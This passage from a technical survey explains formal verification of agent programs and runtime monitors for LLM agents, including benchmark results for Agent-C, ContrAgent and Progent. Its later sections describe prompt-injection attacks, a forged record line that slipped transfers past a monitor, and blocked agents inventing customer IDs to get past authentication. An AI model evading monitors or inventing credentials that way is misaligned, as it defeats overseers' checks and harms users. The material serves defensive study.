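| planning | it is holding its position, or a thruster is broken | x, y and z | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| planning, carrying out the plan and repairing x | it is holding its position | x | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |

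In the second row, AJPF explored only three or four states per second. The third row covers only one thruster because the formula with repair assumptions for all three was too large to process in a reasonable time.

Engineers had tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" program inserted hardware failures, and on a physical test rig, where they could push the satellites off course by hand. AJPF still found situations for which the agent had no suitable plan, such as a thruster breaking after the agent has abandoned the manoeuvre, or breaking again after a successful repair. The programmers added plans for both. Testers could easily miss such situations because they depend on reports arriving in an unusual order, but AJPF finds them by trying every order.

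### Vehicles that join a platoon

Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, applied AJPF to road vehicles that automatically follow a lead vehicle with a professional driver. A vehicle that wants to join must not start changing lanes until the leader agrees. They give two formulas for this requirement. Leaving out the condition that the vehicle has the goal of joining, they are

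∼Do change_lane W B agreement

□∼B agreement → □∼Do change_lane

The operator W means "unless", so the left side stays true until the right side becomes true, or forever if it never does. The first formula is the real requirement. The second, which Kamali and colleagues describe as an instance of the first, is weaker. A vehicle that changes lanes immediately and receives the agreement a minute later satisfies the second formula, because the premise that it never believes it has an agreement is false. In this program, the vehicle does wait, because the plan for changing lanes has the agreement in its guard. But a designer who checked only the second formula would not notice if someone later deleted that guard, provided that the agreement always came eventually.

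Checking one vehicle's agent took around 12 hours. Checking several agents together was infeasible, and AJPF cannot handle timing. Kamali and colleagues therefore built a second, simpler model of the leader and three followers for Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks. This model contains only the messages and commands that the agents exchange with each other and their vehicles. Uppaal took less than three seconds to verify properties such as a joining time of between 50 and 90 seconds.

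Kamali and colleagues prove that the two results can be combined, as long as AJPF's stand-in for the environment allows everything the real vehicles and messages can do. They wrote the Uppaal model by hand, so the combined result also depends on whether that model matches the agent's program.

A slow tool can also influence the design, as it did for the platoon. A safe platoon needs one procedure for temporary communication delays and another for dissolving the platoon when the delays are permanent. AJPF could not verify any property with these two procedures added, so Kamali and colleagues left them out of the verified program.

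### From the Rules of the Air to formulas

Webster and colleagues checked 23 properties of an agent that flies an unmanned aircraft in simulation. Some come from the British Rules of the Air, others from interviews about good airmanship. Three of the rules concern collisions: turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on, take all possible measures to avoid a collision, and never fly dangerously close. A single formula represents all three:

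□(B intruder → ◇B emergency_avoid)

The formula means that whenever the agent believes another aircraft is on a collision course, the agent will eventually believe it has switched to its emergency phase of flight. A separate route planner handles turning right, and the formula assumes that it does so. The formula also sets no deadline, so an agent that switches phases after the collision still satisfies it. An engineer has to establish separately that the switch happens early enough.

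To check the rule that aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart, Webster and colleagues replaced the simple list of percepts with a model of the airspace that includes distance and time. They also report that an earlier version of the agent failed one of the 23 requirements when they checked it with AJPF. They traced the error, corrected the program and checked it again.

### Who decides what the agent may perceive?

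The proof covers only the percepts that the modeller thought of, so if the modeller forgets a sensor reading, AJPF never tests how the agent responds to it.

One approach is to give the agent every combination of percepts, including implausible ones. In a test with adaptive cruise control, these included the driver braking and accelerating at the same time, which a faulty sensor might report. Since AJPF's formulas must hold on every run, a formula that holds for all these combinations also holds if the real environment produces only some of them. A violation, however, may depend on a combination that never occurs.

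The modeller can also find the possible percepts in the code of the satellite component that turns measurements, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, into facts, such as that a thruster is broken. The researchers did this by hand and suggest automating it so that nobody overlooks an input.

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* argues that any model of the real world contains assumptions and that it is better to state them openly. AJPF showed that the rescue robot, if it never sees anyone, eventually believes it has visited every square. A separate proof shows that the robot actually finds the person if its sensors and motors work and the person stays still. The proof fails without the last assumption, because the person could move into a square that the robot has already checked. Since the theorem states this assumption, readers can decide whether it is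 realistic.

I find these replies convincing for the content of the percepts but less so for their timing and source. In the satellite checks, percepts could change only when the agent acted, because the modellers treated reasoning as instantaneous. The models included only messages that the other agents' code can send, which excludes corrupted messages and hostile senders. These restrictions remove runs that could happen in practice, so a formula that is true under them may be false without them.

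A stated assumption may also be false. The satellite theorem doesn't cover runs in which the agent fails to carry out a plan, and the researchers concede that nobody could realistically guarantee that this never happens. They would like to prove probabilistic statements instead, for example that an agent whose sensors and actions are each right 98% of the time avoids bad states 97% of the time.

Engineers can also test the agent in a simulated world, as in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026), or monitor it after deployment. A simulation can include a more detailed environment than AJPF can handle, but it covers only the runs the engineers try.

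### Proofs for every size of problem

AJPF checked the rescue robot on a grid of three by three squares. A larger grid needs a new and slower check, but for some properties a proof can cover all sizes at once. Take the property that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty:

□(B leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

The property is true at the start, when the robot does not believe leave. The robot adds leave only when it believes found or area_empty. No plan deletes found or any fact of the form empty(X), and the set of squares never changes, so neither belief can be lost later. The property therefore holds on a grid of any size. This is the same kind of induction used for the date property of the shopping agent.

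de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, introduced the language GOAL together with a logic for such proofs, and used it to prove an example program correct. Researchers have since formalised parts of GOAL in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

| | Program model checking | Theorem proving |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | one program with fixed, finite inputs | possibly every size of problem |
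| Human work | list the percepts, write the formula | also find the proof |
| If the property is false | a run that violates it | often only a proof that does not succeed |
| Main limit | number of states | difficulty of the proof |

A proof about GOAL programs also relies on the formal definition of the language. If the interpreter deviates from that definition, the proof may not apply to the running agent. AJPF avoids this problem because it uses the interpreter itself.

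### Beliefs about the future

In AJPF's formulas, the belief operator B can apply only to a simple fact, so they cannot express that the agent believes it will eventually reach its goal. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, which can express this, the agent considers several worlds possible, each with its own branching future, and believes whatever is true in all of them. Desires and intentions work the same way, with their own sets of worlds.

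La Torre and Parlato (2020), in *On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities*, illustrate changing beliefs with a robot that fetches beer and opens the door. At first, it doesn't know whether there is beer in the refrigerator or whether anyone is at the door, so it starts with four possible worlds. After it comes back without beer, only the two worlds without beer remain. When the doorbell rings, it rules out the worlds in which nobody is at the door. After it opens the door and returns, it is again unsure whether anyone is there.

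Model checking is PSPACE-complete when belief, desire and intention operators are added to computation tree logic. Checking takes longer than for computation tree logic alone because the agent's beliefs depend on what is true in every world at the same moment, so each node of the combined graph has to record the current state of all the worlds. Twenty worlds with three states each can give 3²⁰ combinations, about 3.5 billion.

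La Torre and Parlato's algorithm takes time exponential in the number of worlds but polynomial in the length of the formula. The exponential growth may still be a problem, because each independent fact the agent is unsure about doubles the number of worlds. La Torre and Parlato built a prototype and tried it on a handful of small examples.

### When each inference takes time and memory

The semantics behind evolution frames treats an agent as if it drew all its conclusions at once, but a real agent needs time for each inference and memory for the intermediate results. *Verifying time, memory and communication bounds in systems of reasoning agents* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2008) models both.

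In their model, a reasoner has a store of premises and a small working memory whose cells each hold one formula. In one step, the reasoner can copy a premise into memory or draw one inference from formulas already there. The result may overwrite any cell, including one the inference just used.

Suppose a building agent has the facts smoke, heat, badge and motion, and three rules:

fire ← smoke ∧ heat

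occupied ← badge ∧ motion

evacuate ← fire ∧ occupied

The agent can make two kinds of inference. It can join two formulas with ∧, and it can apply a rule if the rule and its whole body are both in memory. With three memory cells, it can derive evacuate in 13 steps.

| Step | What the agent does | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | copies smoke and heat | smoke; heat |
| 3 | joins them | smoke ∧ heat; heat |
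| 4 | copies the rule for fire | smoke ∧ heat; rule for fire |
| 5 | applies it | fire; rule for fire |
| 6, 7 | copies badge and motion | fire; badge; motion |
| 8 | joins them | fire; badge ∧ motion; motion |
| 9 | copies the rule for occupied | fire; badge ∧ motion; rule for occupied |
| 10 | applies it | fire; occupied; rule for occupied |
| 11 | joins fire and occupied | fire ∧ occupied; occupied; rule for occupied |
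| 12 | copies the rule for evacuate | fire ∧ occupied; occupied; rule for evacuate |
| 13 | applies it | fire ∧ occupied; evacuate; rule for evacuate |

With two cells, the agent can never derive evacuate. It would need fire and occupied in memory at the same time, and it has to derive both because neither is a premise. If it derives occupied last, badge ∧ motion and the rule for occupied fill both cells just before that step. The result overwrites one of them and the other stays in memory, so there is no room for fire. The same happens if it derives fire last.

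A fourth cell would not make this derivation faster, because the agent would still have to copy all seven premises and draw six inferences. Extra memory saves time when the agent needs an intermediate result twice. Alechina and colleagues derive the counterpart of smoke ∧ heat ∧ evacuate from premises of the same form. This takes 17 steps with three cells, because the reasoner has to derive smoke ∧ heat a second time, and 14 steps with four.

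For larger rule sets, the necessary memory is hard to work out by hand. Albore, Alechina and colleagues (2006), in *Model-Checking Memory Requirements of Resource-Bounded Reasoners*, found that the amount may not be obvious even for simple problems. But a reasoner with a fixed number of memory cells and a finite set of possible formulas has finitely many states, so a model checker can search them. The designer uses it to check AG ∼B evacuate, which states that the agent never believes *evacuate*. If this is false, the counterexample is a derivation of *evacuate*.

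Several agents can share a derivation. In another example, Alechina and colleagues consider the four formulas A ∨ B, ¬A ∨ B, A ∨ ¬B and ¬A ∨ ¬B, which cannot all be true. A single agent needs three memory cells to derive the contradiction and passes through eight memory states, counting the empty one at the start. Two agents that both have all four formulas need only two cells each and six memory states if one can copy one formula from the other. If they cannot communicate, two cells each are not enough.

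Other work applies the idea to the rule-based systems that companies use. In *Verifying space and time requirements for resource-bounded agents*, Bertoli, Ghidini and Serafini encode a reasoner of the kind that handles business rules and show how derivation length changes with memory size. In *Verifying time and communication costs of rule-based reasoners*, Alechina, Logan and colleagues determine how many rounds of rule application and how many messages a group of agents needs.

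These checks establish that the agent can reach a conclusion on some run (EF), not that it does so on every run (AF). The 13 steps above are one possible order, and an agent that keeps copying the wrong premises may never finish. A designer who needs a guarantee has to model the strategy the real agent uses to choose its next step, then check that it derives evacuate on every run.

Delays matter even more with default negation, which these models do not include. Suppose a monitoring agent has the rules safe ← not alarm and alarm ← smoke ∧ heat, and learns of smoke and heat in the same event. In an evolution frame, its next belief set contains alarm but not safe. A real agent that needs five steps to derive alarm may apply the first rule in the meantime and believe safe during a fire. The transition graph has no node for that moment, so checking the graph cannot find the fault.

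## What can be guaranteed by monitoring the agent while it runs?

All the checks so far need a model of the agent and a description of the events it may receive. Sometimes a designer has neither. The owner of the monitoring agent may be unable to list every rule staff will send. An agent whose decisions come from a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, has no rules a model checker could read. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) calls a system a black box if we have no reliable model of it and can only observe its behaviour.

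A monitor is a program that follows the actual run and gives a verdict after each step. It needs no event class, but it checks only that run, not all possible runs.

### What a finite run can settle

At any moment the monitor has seen only finitely many steps. Its verdict is "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the requirement, "false" if none does, and "?" otherwise. The table uses linear temporal logic, with G for "always" and F for "eventually", and assumes the monitor has no model, so anything may happen next.

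| Requirement | When the verdict becomes true | When it becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: G ∼b | never | when the agent believes b |
| Goal: F g | when the agent believes g | never |
| Goal with a deadline: g within ten events | when the agent believes g in time | after ten events without g |
| Response: G(request → F reply) | never | never |

As with any liveness property, no finite run can refute F g, but adding a deadline turns the goal into a safety property. The response property is harder to monitor than a plain goal because no finite run can confirm it either. Its verdict stays "?" forever, since any finite run can continue in a way that answers every request or in a way that leaves one unanswered. If each reply has a deadline, the first missed deadline refutes the property.

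A monitor can reach more verdicts if it has a model of the agent. For example, an early remove(m) makes success impossible for the mail agent whose event class lacks save(m). A monitor with that agent's transition graph can reject F success as soon as remove(m) arrives.

Many agents work in sessions, and the end of a session acts as a deadline. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, therefore divide the verdict "?" into "currently satisfied" and "currently violated". While a request is unanswered, the response property is currently violated, but a reply can still change the verdict to "currently satisfied". When the session ends, the current verdict becomes final.

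### Detecting a violation or blocking it

A monitor that examines the agent's beliefs after each update can only report an undesired state that already exists. To prevent one, the monitor must work out an update's effect before the agent carries it out. For the monitoring agent, the monitor could compute the belief set each incoming report would produce and refuse the report if that set contains both safe and alarm. If the agent starts in an acceptable state, this enforces AG ∼(safe ∧ alarm) whatever reports arrive, without anyone having to list them in advance.

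But the monitor might block a real alarm. If the owner requires the agent to accept every alarm, the monitor must block either the patrol or the manager's rule before the alarm arrives, as the earlier policy does. To find the last step at which blocking still helps, the designer needs the same backward search, and therefore a model. Without a model, the monitor can guarantee avoidance only if it is allowed to block every step that could complete a violation.

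Blocking is even less help with goals, because refusing the wrong steps does not make the agent take the right one.

### When the monitor sees only part of the run

If some events are hidden, the monitor can keep a list of all the states that fit its observations. It gives a definite verdict only if that verdict is correct for every state on the list.

A smoke detector can illustrate one of Bollig's examples. While it works, the detector sends a routine signal at every step. At some step it may develop a fault that the monitor cannot see. It still sends the routine signal at that step and the next, then sends a warning signal at every later step. The requirement is that no fault ever occurs.

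| Step | Signal | States that fit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | routine | healthy; failed at step 1 | ? |
| 2 | routine | healthy; failed at step 1; failed at step 2 | ? |
| 3 | warning | failed at step 1 | false |

At each step, the monitor computes which states could follow from those on its list and deletes any that do not match the new signal. A detector that was still healthy after step 2, or failed at step 2, would have sent a routine signal at step 3. If the third signal had been routine, the monitor would have ruled out a fault at step 1, but the verdict would have remained "?" because a later fault was still possible.

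A monitor cannot detect a fault if the faulty detector keeps sending routine signals forever. If the detector always sends the warning eventually, after any number of routine signals, the monitor will detect every fault, but the delay has no limit. Bollig treats whether an observer will always detect a fault as a model-checking problem to be solved before the run. The designer therefore still needs a model of how hidden faults affect the visible signals.

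The alarm agent that can receive a tautology has the same problem. A monitor that starts in the middle of a run and observes only the agent's beliefs must keep both alerted nodes on its list, because these nodes have the same beliefs but respond differently to the tautology.

### Temporal rules for language-model agents

An agent driven by a language model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, for example to send an email or issue a refund. A monitor can check the name and arguments of each call even though the model itself is a black box. These checks also offer some protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads.

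*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of LLM agents. Fifteen studies check plans before execution, eight check actions during the run, and six examine the run afterwards. The other nine have no defined time for checking. Temporal logic is the most common formal basis, used in 13 studies. These counts are approximate because a repeated search found ten eligible studies that the first had missed.

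One of the eight runtime systems is Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built to check each tool call before it takes effect. Its specification language has five basic statements:

- `Forall`: every call to a tool meets a condition.
- `Exists`: some call meets a condition.
- `Before`: a call requires an earlier call.
- `After`: a call requires a later call.
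- `Seq`: two calls occur in a given order.

Conditions can refer to a call's arguments, the results of earlier calls and the data the tools store. For example, a customer-service agent may look up an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer.

Agent-C translates the rules and all calls so far, including the proposed one, into first-order logic. An SMT solver, which tests whether formulas about numbers, text and other data can be true together, then looks for a continuation that satisfies the rules. If there is none, the language model has to generate a different call. Requiring every continuation to satisfy the rules would be too strict. For example, if the agent must close each file after opening it, Agent-C could never let the agent open a file, because the agent might not close it.

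Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

| Model and setting | Runs that follow the rules, without → with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
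| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

In 17 further shop tasks, the simulated user tried to make the agent break the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. The perfect scores are unsurprising, since Agent-C refuses every call that breaks a rule. The agents also completed more tasks with Agent-C, probably because they had to look for a permitted call instead of failing, and this result is more informative. With the smaller model Qwen3-32B, the checks raised the average task time from 333 to 480 seconds.

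Agent-C's correctness proof covers only runs that end with every rule satisfied. If the language model stops while a file is still open, Agent-C can end the run with an error but cannot force the call that closes it. The guarantee also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. The rules do not restrict what the agent writes to the user.

### Contracts between the agent and its environment

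Xiao and colleagues write their rules as contracts in linear temporal logic for finite runs. Each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. In one example, the agent must obtain approval before making a refund, and the refund may not exceed 42 dollars. If the agent proposes a 50-dollar refund after approval, their system, ContrAgent, blocks the call.

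A contract can also require a particular tool call as the agent's next action. ContrAgent then rejects anything else, so the obligation must be met in one step. If the environment violates an assumption, the agent no longer has to meet the guarantee. ContrAgent can withhold an input or a tool's result that would violate an assumption, but withholding a result does not undo what the tool has already done.

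Each contract corresponds to two finite automata, one for the assumption and one for the guarantee. To save work, ContrAgent does not build them in full. After each step it simplifies what remains of the formula, and it reports a violation when the formula reduces to "false". The report may come after the violation has become unavoidable. For instance, the simplification might not reduce "eventually reply, and never reply" to "false", even though it is impossible to satisfy. Agent-C's search for a continuation is designed to find such contradictions immediately.

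Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures. They used 40 tasks from each of seven domains.

| Protection | Success on permitted tasks | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| none | 91% | 32% |
| procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

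ContrAgent added a median of 0.135 seconds per task, compared with 1.34 seconds for the second language model.

The guarantee covers only what the contracts specify. In recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, ContrAgent found about 75% of the unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the unsafe runs it missed to missing contracts, because correcting the most influential input to the checks raised the share found by only 0.3 percentage points.

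They also replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Contracts written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. Most of the attacks they missed involved no malicious tool call, for example because the harm was in the agent's written answer. The result may be optimistic because the contracts took each task's legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a deployed monitor would not have.

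### What the record has to contain

A rule about earlier events is useful only if the monitor has a reliable record of them. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined this with metric first-order temporal logic, whose formulas can refer to individual data values and set time limits. They ran MonPoly, an existing monitor for this logic, on recorded runs from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from tool calls that look harmless individually.

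Their five general rules require approval before a risky action, such as deleting data or transferring money. The first is

□∀a (destructive(a) → ◆approved(a))

where ◆ means "at some earlier time". At least one rule was violated in 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, but also in 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs. The AgentDojo records contain no approvals, so the monitor raised an alarm at every action it classified as risky. For banking tasks, it flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking.

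A more specific rule permits transfers only to payees who appear in earlier account data. In banking, this reduced false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0% compared with the general rule for payments, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. Attackers can also write to the record, and a single planted line that looked like an account entry got 94% of the flagged transfers past the rule. Kekatos and colleagues then accepted only payees returned by a lookup that the agent itself had requested. This blocked all the tested forgeries without changing the detection rate. An attacker who controls the lookup service could still get forged payees past the monitor.

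A monitor can prevent harm only if it raises an alarm early enough. In the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases and at that call in 17.7%. There was no alarm in the other 29.9%. These figures come from replaying old runs, so they do not show what the agents would have done if a monitor had blocked them.

The logic can also express deadlines. One rule permits a data export only if the user consented less than 24 hours earlier. The benchmarks don't record times, so Kekatos and colleagues tested this rule on logs they wrote themselves.

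### When a blocked agent tries something else

Dantas and colleagues describe a τ-bench experiment in which monitors blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, the agents found other unsafe routes, for example by inventing customer IDs to get past authentication. The survey calls the loss in task completion the "verifier tax".

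Agent-C's results on the same benchmark show that blocking does not always have this effect. Its rule for orders compares the result of the identity lookup with the order's owner, so the agent cannot satisfy the rule by inventing an identifier. Also, the evidence for the verifier tax comes from a single study. Still, a designer should measure both how many tasks the agent completes safely and how many unsafe calls the monitor blocks.

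### When the rules change during the run

Fixed rules are often too broad or too narrow, because an agent may not know which tools and recipients it needs until it is working on a task. In *Progent*, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), a language model writes a policy for each task, listing the tool calls the agent may make, and proposes changes as new information arrives. Before a change takes effect, an SMT solver compares the calls permitted by the old and new policies. The system applies the change automatically if it permits no new calls, and otherwise requires approval.

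In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has sent by email.

| Before step | Proposed change | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | permit a search for Alice's email | initial policy |
| 2 | permit reading emails, looking up the user's Slack name and sending Slack messages | needs approval |
| 3 | restrict Slack messages to the recipient alice | automatic |
| 4 | permit sending email, as an instruction hidden in another email demands | needs approval, which the approver can refuse |

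The set of permitted calls therefore cannot grow without approval, even if the attacker deceives the language model that writes the policy. This holds only if a change that removes one permission and adds another also needs approval. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of policy changes needed approval. The guarantee does not cover harmful uses of permitted calls, such as sending alice a misleading Slack message, or cases where an approver accepts the attacker's request.

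Removing permissions preserves avoidance properties, because every run that remains possible was possible before. But it can make goals unreachable. For example, an agent that opens a file and then loses permission to close it can no longer satisfy a rule that requires closing the file.

Even this comparison of old and new permissions is not enough when a permission can be used up. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an agent that may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The first permission covers one deletion of B, and the second covers one deletion of A. Each deletion uses up the first permission that covers it. Someone then extends the first permission to cover either object.

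| Attempted deletions | Original permissions | Extended permissions |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | both succeed | A succeeds, B fails |
| B, then A | both succeed | both succeed |
| A, then A again | the second fails | both succeed |

The extension breaks a legitimate sequence and permits a forbidden one. Reversing the extension would restore the sequence A followed by B, so narrowing a permission can also make new sequences possible.

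Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues therefore check whether the new permissions can match every successful use of the old ones, step by step, and verify the match with the proof assistant Lean. In a test with 51 changes, their method certified all 21 that preserved the agent's legitimate sequences of calls and none of the 30 that did not. The result assumes that calls happen one at a time and that outside services respond identically under both policies. A match also does not establish that the new permissions are safe. For example, raising an agent's limit from one report to two preserves every existing sequence but permits an unwanted second message.

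*VEPA* (2026) checks a different condition before it accepts a new rule. No possible event may match both a rule that permits it and one that forbids it. If an event could match both, VEPA rejects the update, whereas causal rejection would let the newer rule override the older one. This prevents contradictory decisions, but a dangerous permission still passes if no existing rule forbids the same event.

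*Trident* (2026) limits what an update can do. Its language model may select rules from a fixed library and narrow them, but it may not write new rules or widen existing ones. Adding a permission requires a checked amendment that the user confirms, and the result must stay within a root policy that does not change during the task. If a designer can prove an avoidance property for every run the root policy permits, that property still holds after every such update.
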